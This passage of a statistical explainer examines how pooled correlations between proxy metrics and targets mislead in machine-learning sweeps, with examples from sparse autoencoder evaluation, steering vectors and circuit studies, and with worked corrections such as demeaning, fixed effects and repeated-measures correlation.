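A team that wanted to use length would therefore have to compare answers to the same question rather than apply a single cutoff to all questions. In the mathematics contests, R1-32B's correct answers to hard questions averaged 14,400 tokens, while its wrong answers to easy questions averaged 13,700. A limit of 14,000 tokens would remove many of the correct answers to hard questions and keep many of the wrong answers to easy ones.

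The within-question correlation also does not show that cutting reasoning short would help. Feng and colleagues suggest that length largely reflects failed attempts. They found that the fraction of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted correctness more consistently than length did, and that editing these lines out of incorrect reasoning significantly improved accuracy. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on short reasoning, and it reached 57.9% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 56.3% after training on reasoning of random length. That gain is far smaller than the accuracy gaps between the shortest and longest answers.

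### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Accuracy on test data similar to a model's training data is the usual proxy for its accuracy on data that differ from the training data (shifted data). Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image models on both kinds of data and found a strong positive relation between the two accuracies on most of the benchmarks they examined. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of the shifted data on which models with higher accuracy on the similar data tend to have lower accuracy.

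This could happen if models rely on a cue that stops working. Suppose that most training photographs of cows show them on grass. A model that uses the grass as evidence may gain accuracy on familiar photographs and lose it on photographs of cows on a beach. If beaches are rare in the shifted data, overall accuracy will hide the loss, as in this invented example:

| Model | Familiar data | Shifted, 80% of examples | Shifted, other 20% | All shifted data |
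|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| B | 80% | 65% | 50% | 62% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 40% | 72% |

Accuracy on familiar data correlates at +1 with accuracy on all the shifted data and at −1 with accuracy on the smaller subset. Model C is the better choice for a team whose users send a typical mix of photographs, but model A is better if those users mostly send photographs like the ones in the smaller subset.

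The arithmetic differs from that of pooled runs. A pooled run belongs to only one stratum, whereas here every model faces every subset. Let X be a model's accuracy on familiar data, Y₁ and Y₂ its accuracies on the two subsets, and w₁ and w₂ the subsets' shares of the examples. Overall accuracy on shifted data is w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂, so across models

cov(X, Y) = w₁ cov(X, Y₁) + w₂ cov(X, Y₂)

The overall covariance has no between-group term, so if the covariance is negative in every subset, it must be negative overall. Averaging over test examples therefore can't produce an aggregation reversal, but it can hide mixed signs. The overall covariance can be positive even when the covariance is negative on more than half of the examples, if accuracy rises steeply enough on the rest. In the table, accuracy rises by 1.5 points per point of familiar accuracy in the larger subset and falls by 1 point in the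 smaller, so the overall slope is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.

Salaudeen and colleagues found their subsets by searching for examples with a negative relation, so the convincing test is whether the relation stays negative for models not used in the search.

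## Interpretability sweeps

Interpretability research tries to explain how a network produces its outputs. Its target is often impossible to measure, because nobody has a list of the true features or mechanisms inside a language model. Researchers therefore judge explanations by proxies, and usually validate one proxy against another over a sweep.

Many of these sweeps concern the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the activations x at one layer as a sum of a few learned features:

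f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

reconstruction = W_D f + b_D

Each entry of f gives the activity of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is the direction that feature contributes. In the basic design, training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the entries of f, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers hope each feature will then represent one recognizable concept.

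The training objective does not measure whether this happens. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. Pressure for sparsity can also distort features. For example, an SAE may learn one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal except pig", instead of separate features for "pig" and "mammal".

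### The axes of an SAE sweep

SAE sweeps usually vary the architecture, L0 (the average number of features active on an input), the width (the total number of features) and the base model whose activations the SAE reconstructs. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with seven architectures, widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and L0 from 20 to 1,000. They scored each SAE on eight metrics.

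Many of the metrics correlate strongly with L0. A lower L0 often makes features easier for people to interpret, while a higher one improves reconstruction. But increasing the width generally improves both. Interpretability and reconstruction therefore tend to move in opposite directions along one axis and together along the other, as in this invented sweep (interpretability score, then reconstruction score):

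| Width | L0 of 50 | L0 of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 80; 90 | 74; 96 |
| 65,000 | 84; 93 | 78; 99 |

The pooled correlation is −0.50. If the sweep covered a narrower range of L0, so that L0 had half as much effect on both scores, the pooled correlation would be +0.14. Two laboratories could find correlations of opposite sign because one swept a wider range of L0.

As width grows, most architectures get worse at separating concepts, but the Matryoshka design, which trains nested sets of features so that the smaller sets also work alone, generally improves on one test of this. Its advantage on that test appears in Gemma-2-2B but not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may represent the tested concepts too weakly. They advise training each new kind of SAE at several sparsities, with directly comparable baselines, because an apparent improvement may otherwise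 come only from a different L0.

### Interpretability and steering

SAE features can be used to steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, which pushes its output toward a concept. Researchers often assume that interpretable features steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). They used 90 SAEs with 16,384 features each, one for every combination of three base models, five architectures and six sparsity levels.

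For the interpretability score, a language model described a feature after seeing text that activated it, then predicted which of 14 further passages would activate it. The score was the share of correct predictions. For the steering score, a language model rated steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The three ratings were combined using their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Scoring one SAE took 8 to 12 minutes for interpretability and 15 to 23 hours for steering, so a reliable proxy would save a lot of time.

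| SAEs compared | Number | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 | |
| L0 near 50 | 15 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| L0 near 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| L0 near 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| L0 near 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| L0 near 520 | 15 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| L0 near 820 | 15 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | 0.26 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
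| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The coefficients have mixed signs across sparsity levels and across architectures, but none of the three negative ones is statistically significant. With 15 SAEs, the tau between two unrelated scores would fall between about −0.37 and 0.37 in 95% of cases. The downward trend across sparsity levels is better supported than any single negative value. A line fitted to the six coefficients falls by 0.13 per level, nearly three times its standard error if the six groups are independent. Interpretability thus seems to be a useful guide to steering for very sparse SAEs and a poor one for dense SAEs.

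The pooled tau of 0.30 partly reflects differences in sparsity (L0). Ignoring ties, the group coefficients and pair counts imply a tau of 0.17 among pairs of SAEs at the same sparsity level and 0.32 among pairs at different levels. The 95% interval for the average tau within levels is −0.03 to 0.36, so there may be no association at fixed L0. The same calculation for base models gives 0.33 within models and 0.28 between them, so pooling the three models did not create the overall association.

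L0 can affect the interpretability score even if the features are equally clear, because it changes how many of the judge's test passages activate the feature. Ten of the 14 passages are random windows of 21 tokens. The average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens at an L0 of 50 and on 5% at an L0 of 820. If activity were evenly spread and independent, and any nonzero activation counted, about 6% of random windows would activate the feature at an L0 of 50 and 66% at an L0 of 820.

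### Strata that still mix base models

Wang and colleagues present their averages over groups as a granulated Kendall coefficient, which should compare SAEs that differ on only one axis, but the group sizes show that their groups vary on two. The 15 SAEs at one sparsity level are five architectures on three base models, and the 18 SAEs of one architecture are six sparsity levels on three base models. In both kinds of group, about 71% of the pairs are SAEs trained on different base models.

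The coefficient of −0.22 may therefore come from differences between base models. If tau were +0.3 among SAEs on the same model, a tau of only −0.43 among SAEs on different models would produce −0.22 overall. A team choosing an architecture for one base model at one sparsity level needs the correlation among the five SAEs that share that model and level. The study has 18 such groups, and averaging tau over them would give the correct coefficient for that choice.

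Matching by sparsity is also approximate. In TopK designs, researchers set L0 directly by keeping a fixed number of features. For ReLU and gated SAEs, Wang and colleagues instead chose six penalty strengths and matched the SAEs by rank. Training then determines the L0 of each SAE, so L0 may differ between SAEs in the same group.

### A change of target

Wang and colleagues next selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. The correlation with interpretability dropped to −0.07 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.07). They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among effective steering features.

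However, this second analysis replaces the steering score with the percentage gain from selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE from 0.10 to 0.25 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but it gains 100% while the other gains 150%. Because the gain is divided by the original score, a positive correlation between interpretability and that score pushes the correlation between interpretability and the gain downward. The correlation of −0.07 suggests that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but it does not show whether interpretability predicts how well the selected features steer.

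### Sparsity and dominant features

An association can also keep its sign within groups of SAEs that share a width and architecture. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured dominance, a feature's share of all feature activity on an input. The ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of activity, and for over 30% in some SAEs. In SAEs trained on the small language model GPT-2, greater sparsity went with greater dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture, so differences in width or architecture cannot explain the association.

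Part of this relation may be arithmetic. The average share of the active features is 10% when ten are active on an input and 1% when a hundred are. A correlation can therefore hold in almost every stratum and still be weak evidence of how sparsity affects feature quality.

Dominance also affects what an SAE's average interpretability score means. Zhang and Wang asked a language model to rank three passages by how strongly they would activate a feature, given only a description of that feature. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. About 65% of SAEs scored lower on their dominant features. Across architectures, the difference ranged from 5.9 points lower for dominant features in BatchTopK SAEs to 1.7 points higher in gated SAEs, though the gated result was not significant.

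Wang and colleagues averaged interpretability over 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. This average gives rarely active features the same weight as dominant ones. Two SAEs could therefore have the same proxy value even if their most active features differ in interpretability.

### When metrics agree

Agreement between metrics is often the only check available, but it depends heavily on which SAEs are compared. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained two sets of four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. One set was deliberately varied, with two architectures at an L0 of 50 or 100. The other contained Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested widths each training step used.

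The rankings by different metrics had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44 across the varied set and 0.08 across the similar set. One metric predicts a label from either one or ten features, and these two versions had a correlation of −0.4 in the similar set. The metrics could therefore help to choose between quite different kinds of SAE, but they gave little consistent guidance on a small change to one design, which is the more common decision.

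The low agreement in these figures may mean that the metrics are noisy rather than that they measure different things. Two unrelated rankings of four SAEs have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 37.5% of the time. The similar SAEs also had nearly equal scores, so random variation could easily change their order. Chanin trained each of them from three random seeds and divided the variation in each metric into differences between designs, differences between seeds and changes during training. Only seven of 34 metrics showed reliable differences between designs, and four of those measured reconstruction or the share of features in use.

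### Broken and perfect SAEs

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, to compare metrics with the true features. He added four controls: two SAEs with random weights, one with its feature directions shuffled, and a "perfect oracle" that used the true features. The table gives the metrics' Spearman correlations with two measures of true quality. Direction match measures how similar the learned features are to the true ones, and firing accuracy measures whether features are active at the right times.

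| Metric | True quality | With controls | Trained SAEs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Direction match | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing | Firing accuracy | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| TPP | Direction match | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| TPP | Firing accuracy | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| SCR | Direction match | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| SCR | Firing accuracy | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Sparse probing tests how well a few features predict a label. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most important for recognizing one class and checks whether the other classes can still be recognized. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned an accidental association, such as between profession and gender, and tests whether removing a few features, in this case those for gender, corrects the classifier.

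The clearest change is in the correlation between TPP and firing accuracy, which four controls among 39 SAEs weakened from −0.69 to −0.22. Controls like these lie at the extremes of true quality, so they can contribute a large between-group term. They are useful for checking that a metric can detect a broken SAE, but ranking working SAEs is much harder.

In smaller panels with altered artificial data, the effect was larger and could raise or lower the correlation with direction match. For sparse probing in one panel, the correlation was 0.68 with controls and 0.00 without them. For a version of TPP in another panel, it was −0.03 with controls and 0.90 without them. Each panel had only five trained SAEs, so the exact values mean little. Chanin attributes the 0.00 correlation to direction match rising and then falling with L0, rather than to a failure of sparse probing.

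SCR also had negative correlations with true quality, but these came from a flaw in the metric, not from pooling. Among the 35 trained SAEs, which varied in architecture and L0, its correlation with direction match was 0.65 when the test removed ten features and −0.64 when it removed 500. Even when the test removed only ten features, 11 of the trained SAEs outscored the perfect oracle. When it removed 500, scores also fell during the training of all four varied SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, although architecture and target L0 stayed fixed within each run. Stratifying by architecture and L0 would not fix this, because SCR can score a perfect SAE below an imperfect one.

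Chanin recommends abandoning both SCR and TPP. This weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, since these were among the metrics on which they did best in SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs also did well on sparse probing, which passed more of the checks.

### Circuits from five models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether structure is a good proxy for mechanism, meaning whether circuits with different connections also work differently. It used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must predict D. The study had five conditions, four with tokens from different frequency bands of the pretraining data and one mixed control. It extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

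Circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger, and circuits from different bands used different connections. But connections found in only one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions from the same band produced different circuits. Much of the structural variation within a model therefore seems to come from the extraction method.

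This may help explain why two of the study's measurements are strongly correlated across all models but not within a single model. If the circuits of one model differ mainly through extraction noise and perform almost equally well, there is little variation in performance for structure to predict. Differences between models are larger and dominate the pooled data. Each model contributes 15 circuits, so 81% of all pairs compare circuits from different models.

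A correlation between structure and performance could also change with the performance test, even if the circuits stayed the same. A common test keeps all outgoing connections from any component with at least one selected outgoing connection, while a stricter test keeps only the selected connections. The common test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The methods could detect a real difference in mechanism. They revealed differences in both structure and function in small transformers trained to copy from the prompt under one cue and recall a memorized answer under another. On the original task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones.

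### Predicting whether a steering vector will work

Grouping can also show which of several proxies to keep. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied steering vectors made without an SAE. Each vector is the average difference between a model's activations for desired and undesired answers. The target, steerability, is how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer rises as one adds more of the vector.

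One proxy was the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of activations within the two sets of answers. Another was intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the individual differences between answers occupy.

In a simulation, Bhattarai and Alhanai mixed a known direction with other features and measured how closely the steering vector recovered it. Their 300 configurations varied in the number of dimensions, the number of features, their overlap and how many were active. They ran each configuration with five strengths of the true signal and four random seeds. The table gives Spearman correlations with recovery.

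| Proxy | All 6,000 runs | Median within a configuration |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Alignment of individual differences with the vector | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.42 | 0.006 |

Intrinsic dimension correlates with recovery when the runs are pooled, but is almost unrelated to it within a typical configuration. It rises with the number of active features, which differs between configurations. The correlation for manifold capacity, a measure of how easily the two sets of activations can be separated, falls by about half within configurations, while the correlations for the other two proxies do not fall. Signal strength is the only setting that varies within a configuration, and it should raise both SNR and recovery, so the within-configuration correlation of 0.92 is evidence that SNR predicts recovery, not that it causes recovery.

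The results from real models are less clear-cut. The study used six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets: 26 on personality and values, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. Each combination of dataset and layer was one data point. The table gives the range of Pearson correlations with steerability across the six models.

| Comparison | SNR | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
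| All datasets and layers | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.16 to 0.39 |
| Personality and values datasets | 0.58 to 0.81 | −0.29 to −0.07 |
| Truthfulness datasets | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.19 to 0.55 |
| Safety datasets | 0.77 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.62 |
| Layer held fixed | 0.64 to 0.79 | −0.02 to 0.30 |
| Dataset held fixed | 0.69 to 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.42 |

The pooled correlation for intrinsic dimension is positive in every model, but the correlation for the personality and values datasets, which make up two thirds of the total, is negative in every model. A team working on personality traits would get the sign wrong if it relied on the pooled figure. SNR has a positive correlation in every row.

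SNR is less reliable for choosing a layer for a particular concept (the last row) than its Pearson correlations suggest. Its Spearman correlations range from 0.43 to 0.70 with the dataset held fixed, compared with 0.62 to 0.79 over all datasets and layers. All these results come from multiple-choice questions, so they do not show whether a model steered with a high-SNR vector still writes ordinary text fluently.

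## Stratifying, demeaning and other corrections

The studies above group their runs in different ways, from computing a separate correlation at each sparsity level to fitting a regression that removes the effect of layer or dataset. All of these corrections use a few basic calculations, and the grid of nine runs at three sizes is small enough to show them in full.

### A procedure for the nine runs

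Before looking at any results, the team writes down which decision the proxy will inform and which axis that decision leaves fixed. It then plots every run, with one colour and one fitted line per stratum, and calculates the figures below from the same runs. The figures cover both ways of grouping the grid.

| | Grouped by size | Grouped by setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.82 | 0.82 |
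| Between-stratum correlation | 1.00 | −0.87 |
| Within-stratum correlation | −0.87 | 1.00 |
| Between slope (points per unit of proxy) | 5 | −1.5 |
| Within slope | −1.5 | 5 |
| Share of proxy variance between strata | 80% | 20% |
| Share of accuracy variance between strata | 97% | 3% |

Which correlation to use depends on the decision. If a memory budget fixes the size, the team needs the within-size correlation of −0.87 and should favour low proxy scores. Setting A has the lowest score at every size and ties for the best accuracy. If the setting is fixed and the team can choose the size, it needs the within-setting correlation of 1.00 and should favour high scores. The pooled correlation of 0.82 applies only to ranking models of unknown size and setting that come from the same mixture.

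### Demeaning, line by line

Three runs per size are too few for a separate correlation at each size to mean much. Demeaning subtracts each size's mean from its runs so that runs of all sizes can be pooled.

| Run | Proxy − size mean | Accuracy − size mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, A | 1 − 2 = −1 | 51 − 50 = 1 | −1 |
| Small, B | 2 − 2 = 0 | 51 − 50 = 1 | 0 |
| Small, C | 3 − 2 = 1 | 48 − 50 = −2 | −2 |
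| Medium, A | 3 − 4 = −1 | 61 − 60 = 1 | −1 |
| Medium, B | 4 − 4 = 0 | 61 − 60 = 1 | 0 |
| Medium, C | 5 − 4 = 1 | 58 − 60 = −2 | −2 |
| Large, A | 5 − 6 = −1 | 71 − 70 = 1 | −1 |
| Large, B | 6 − 6 = 0 | 71 − 70 = 1 | 0 |
| Large, C | 7 − 6 = 1 | 68 − 70 = −2 | −2 |

The products add up to −9, the squared proxy differences to 6 and the squared accuracy differences to 18. The correlation is −9/√(6 × 18) = −0.87, and the slope is −9/6 = −1.5.

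A regression with one intercept per size gives the same slope:

accuracy = intercept for the run's size + b × proxy

Least squares gives b = −1.5, with intercepts of 53, 66 and 79, which economists call fixed effects. The two methods agree because of the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. Under the theorem, we can find a variable's coefficient in a multiple regression by regressing that variable and the outcome each on all the other variables, then regressing the outcome's residuals on the variable's residuals. Here the other variables are indicators of size. The best prediction of a run's proxy score from its size alone is the mean for that size, so the residual is the score demeaned by group, as the course page *An efficient way with one-way fixed effects* states. According to the note *Frisch Waugh Lovell theorem*, Frisch and Waugh proved the result in 1933 for removing a time trend, and Lovell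 extended it in 1963.

Bhattarai and Alhanai used this method to hold layer or dataset fixed in their steering study. They regressed both the proxy and steerability on indicators of layer or dataset, then correlated the residuals. For Spearman's coefficient, they ranked all the observations before removing the group effects. The same procedure gives −0.86 for the nine runs.

One easy mistake is to demean only the proxy. The slope stays at −1.5, but the correlation becomes −0.15, because the differences in accuracy between sizes remain and count as scatter. Another is to use the standard errors from an ordinary regression on the demeaned data. *What Does TWFE Actually Do?*, a tutorial on fixed effects, warns that these are wrong. One reason is that the software doesn't account for the three means already estimated from the data. It uses 7 degrees of freedom for the nine runs instead of 5,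 which makes the standard error 0.33 instead of 0.39.

### Repeated-measures correlation

Psychologists face the same problem when they measure each person several times. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe a coefficient for this purpose and a free R package, rmcorr, that computes it. The method fits parallel lines, one per person, and compares the variation that the common slope explains with the variation left over:

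r_rm = ±√(SS_measure/(SS_measure + SS_error))

SS is a sum of squares, and the coefficient has the same sign as the slope. In the nine runs, sizes take the place of people, and the common slope explains 13.5 of the 18 units of squared variation in accuracy within sizes. The coefficient is therefore −√(13.5/18) = −0.87, the same as the demeaned correlation. With N strata of k runs each, the error has N(k − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 5 here.

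One of their examples is a reversal in data from eleven people who each completed four blocks of a visual search task. Each block had an average reaction time and an accuracy.

| Analysis | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within people | −0.41 | −0.66 to −0.07 |
| Between people's averages | 0.59 | −0.01 to 0.88 |
| All 44 blocks pooled | 0.38 | 0.09 to 0.61 |

Someone who reported only the pooled result would have a statistically significant correlation with the wrong sign for each person's own behaviour. (Bakdash and Marusich interpret the −0.41 as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. But their code correlates reaction time with accuracy, so the negative sign means that people were less accurate in their slower blocks.)

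A coefficient near zero is harder to interpret. Bakdash and Marusich list three possible causes: slopes that differ between people, slopes that are all near zero, and a narrow range of scores. A plot helps to tell them apart.

The first cause is the most dangerous one in a sweep. Suppose the large models in the grid scored 68%, 71% and 71% instead of 71%, 71% and 68%. The slopes by size are then −1.5, −1.5 and +1.5, but demeaning gives a single slope of −0.5 and a correlation of −0.29. That looks like a weak negative relation, although the correlation is −0.87 at the two smaller sizes and +0.87 at the largest.

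The demeaned correlation also gives more weight to strata with more spread. Suppose two strata have equally many runs and a variance of 1 for both variables, with a correlation of 1 in the first stratum and 0 in the second. The demeaned correlation is 1/2. Doubling both variables' standard deviations in the first stratum raises it to (4 + 0)/(4 + 1) = 4/5, though neither stratum's correlation has changed. Bakdash and Marusich state that different linear transformations can be applied to each person's data without affecting the coefficient. This is true of adding constants, but the example shows that rescaling can change the coefficient. Accuracy often varies less among large models that are close to the maximum score, so small models may dominate the result. Dividing by each stratum's standard deviation removes this imbalance, but that standard deviation is unreliable when a stratum has only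 a few runs.

### Separate within and between slopes

Demeaning discards the differences between strata, which matter if the team may also change the size. A model that Yair Mundlak's 1978 work made standard keeps both parts. Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, recommend this form of it as the starting point for grouped data:

target = β₀ + β_W × (proxy − stratum mean) + β_B × (stratum mean) + u + e

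The term u is a random shift shared by all runs in a stratum, and e is the error of a single run. For the nine runs, β₀ is 40, β_W is −1.5 and β_B is 5. The estimate of β_W is the same as the one from demeaning, so including the between slope does not change it.

Mundlak's own version uses the raw proxy score instead of the demeaned one. The coefficient on the stratum mean then becomes β_B − β_W, or 6.5, which is the difference in accuracy per point of stratum mean between runs with the same proxy score. In the grid, small setting C and medium setting A both score 3, and the mean scores for their sizes differ by 2. The regression predicts an accuracy gap of 2 × 6.5 = 13 points, which matches the actual accuracies of 48% and 61%.

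Testing whether this coefficient is zero formally checks whether one line could describe the runs both within and between sizes. If it could, a lower correlation within sizes may only reflect restriction of range. Otherwise, Bell and colleagues advise against combining the slopes. A model that includes u but doesn't separate the slopes still estimates a weighted average of the two. Many analysts nevertheless fit a single slope. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) calls the within-between specification "unfortunately rare" in applied work.

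*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) shows how a single slope can hide two opposing relations. Across 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles, successful attempts lasted hardly longer than failed ones. Among attempts at the same puzzle, successful ones lasted about 27% longer (a slope of 0.24 in log time), but puzzles that more people solved took less time (a slope of −0.54), and the two relations almost cancelled when all attempts were pooled.

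In the same study, the choice of intercepts mattered as much as the method. Wang estimated how the length of a reasoning model's output was related to success on a relational reasoning task. When each problem's intercept was fitted to the models alone, the slope was +0.31. When models and people shared one intercept per problem, it was −0.50. People supplied far more of the data, so the shared intercepts mostly reflected how long people took. Neither slope is reliable, because each model made only five to eight errors. The same choice arises in a sweep with two model families, where one intercept per size is a different correction from one intercept per size and family.

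### Random slopes and matched pairs

If the sign may differ between strata, the model can give each stratum its own slope, β_W + b, where b varies across strata with mean zero. The analysis then estimates the average slope and how much the slopes vary. Suppose the slopes are normally distributed with a mean of −1.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, almost every stratum has a negative slope, but with a standard deviation of 3, about 31% of strata have a positive slope, and the average is a poor predictor of the slope in a new stratum.

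Ignoring this variation also makes the average look more certain than it is. In simulations with 30 or 60 groups, Bell and colleagues found that standard errors were too small whenever slopes varied but the model assumed a common one. They also cite two reanalyses of published studies of countries:

- In data on public debt and economic growth, random slopes left the estimate at −0.021 but tripled its standard error from 0.003 to 0.009.
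- In data on democracy and tariffs, the estimate went from −0.227, which was significant, to −0.143, which was not. A single country, Bangladesh, had been driving the result.

Most sweeps have too few strata for this model. Bakdash and Marusich give five as the usual minimum for estimating variation between strata, and even five slopes give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. With three sizes, printing the three slopes is better.

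Comparing matched pairs doesn't require assuming a straight line. The analyst takes every pair of runs that differ in only one axis and checks whether the run with the higher proxy score also has the better result. The granulated Kendall coefficient averages such comparisons, but the separate counts are more useful. The proxy correctly orders all nine pairs with the same setting, but of the nine pairs of equal size, it orders six wrongly and the other three tie on accuracy. The team often has to choose between two candidates, and these counts show how often the proxy would pick the better one.

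Comparing matched pairs of runs also has weaknesses. Each run appears in several pairs, so nine pairs are not nine independent tests. The difference between two runs contains the noise of both, and a sweep with randomly chosen settings may have no exact matches.

### Removing too much

If subtracting one set of means helps, subtracting two may seem safer. To remove the effects of both size and setting, one subtracts the size mean and the setting mean and adds back the overall mean, a formula that the interactive lesson *TWFE & Manual Demeaning* gives for data on units over time. Small setting C has a proxy score of 3 and an accuracy of 48%, so:

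proxy: 3 − 2 − 5 + 4 = 0

accuracy: 48 − 50 − 58 + 60 = 0

The other eight runs are also zero on both variables, so the correlation can't be calculated. This happens because size and setting have purely additive effects in this grid and together explain all the variation in both variables.

In real data, usually only interactions (settings that have different effects at different sizes) and noise from random seeds remain. A correlation between these remainders can show whether the proxy detects an unusually good combination of setting and size or a lucky seed, but not whether it helps to choose a setting, because the calculation has removed the average differences between settings. Software will still print a coefficient, and a reader may mistake a value near zero for proof that the proxy is useless.

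Demeaning by a mediator, such as training length, or a collider, such as release status, misleads for the same reasons as stratifying by one, and the output doesn't show that anything is wrong.

### Noise within strata

Random error weakens correlations, and it weakens them more within strata than in the pooled data. If the errors in proxy and target are independent of each other and of the true values, then

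observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of target)

Reliability is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the observed ones. Restricting the comparison to one size removes much of the true variance but none of the noise, so reliability falls.

Suppose the values in the nine-run grid are the true ones, and different seeds add noise with a variance of 0.67 to the proxy and 2 to accuracy. These noise variances equal the true variances within each size.

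| | Pooled | Within sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of proxy | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Reliability of accuracy | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| True correlation | 0.82 | −0.87 |
| Expected observed correlation, one seed | 0.73 | −0.43 |
| Expected observed correlation, mean of four seeds | 0.79 | −0.69 |

Noise halves the correlation within sizes but reduces the pooled one by only a tenth. An association that vanishes within sizes may therefore be real but hidden by noise. Independent noise can't explain a true reversal, because it moves the expected correlation toward zero but not past it. Errors shared by the proxy and the target are a bigger problem. If both are measured on the same small set of test questions, an easy set raises both and can produce a positive correlation within strata.

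The best remedy is to train each configuration with several seeds and average the results, which divides the noise variance by the number of seeds. The spread between seeds also gives an estimate of reliability, which allows the observed correlation to be corrected by dividing it by the square root in the formula. Bakdash and Marusich suggest this correction for their coefficient when reliability is known. For one seed it gives −0.43/0.50 = −0.87. The division also doubles the width of the confidence interval, and with a poor estimate of reliability it can produce a correlation below −1, so adding seeds is better than applying the correction.

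Seeds should not be counted as additional runs. Running three settings with ten seeds each still gives only three settings, and a correlation across all the runs would mix differences between settings with differences between seeds.

### How wide the intervals are

Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r. One converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts the endpoints back to correlations. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3) for n runs in one stratum, and 1/√(n − m − 2) for n runs demeaned over m strata.

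For the nine runs, z is −1.32 and the standard error is 1/√(9 − 3 − 2) = 0.5. The limits are −2.30 and −0.34, which convert to correlations of −0.98 and −0.32. For the three runs at a single size, the formula divides by zero, so there is no interval. The next table gives intervals for an observed correlation of −0.5.

| Data | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One stratum of 5 runs | −0.96 to 0.68 |
| One stratum of 20 runs | −0.77 to −0.07 |
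| Five strata of 5 runs, demeaned | −0.77 to −0.09 |

A stratum of five runs can show a clearly negative correlation when the true one is strongly positive, so strata can easily differ in sign by chance. Demeaning five such strata and pooling them narrows the confidence interval for the correlation about as much as having 20 runs in one stratum, provided all five share the same relation.

These intervals also assume that the runs are independent, which is doubtful for a grid. For the nine runs, the standard test of the within-size slope gives a p-value of 0.012. At each size, two accuracies are equal and one is three points lower. If we shuffle accuracies within sizes, the low one has a one in three chance of landing on the highest proxy score. The probability that this happens at all three sizes is 1/27, so the p-value is 0.07 when we also count the equally strong positive result. But the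 same three settings occur at every size. If we keep each setting's three accuracies together when we shuffle, the observed pattern comes up one time in three, so these runs give little evidence about how a fourth setting would behave.

### What to resample

Bootstrap intervals raise the same issue. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed data with replacement and recalculates the correlation each time. The units it resamples should be the kind the conclusion is meant to cover.

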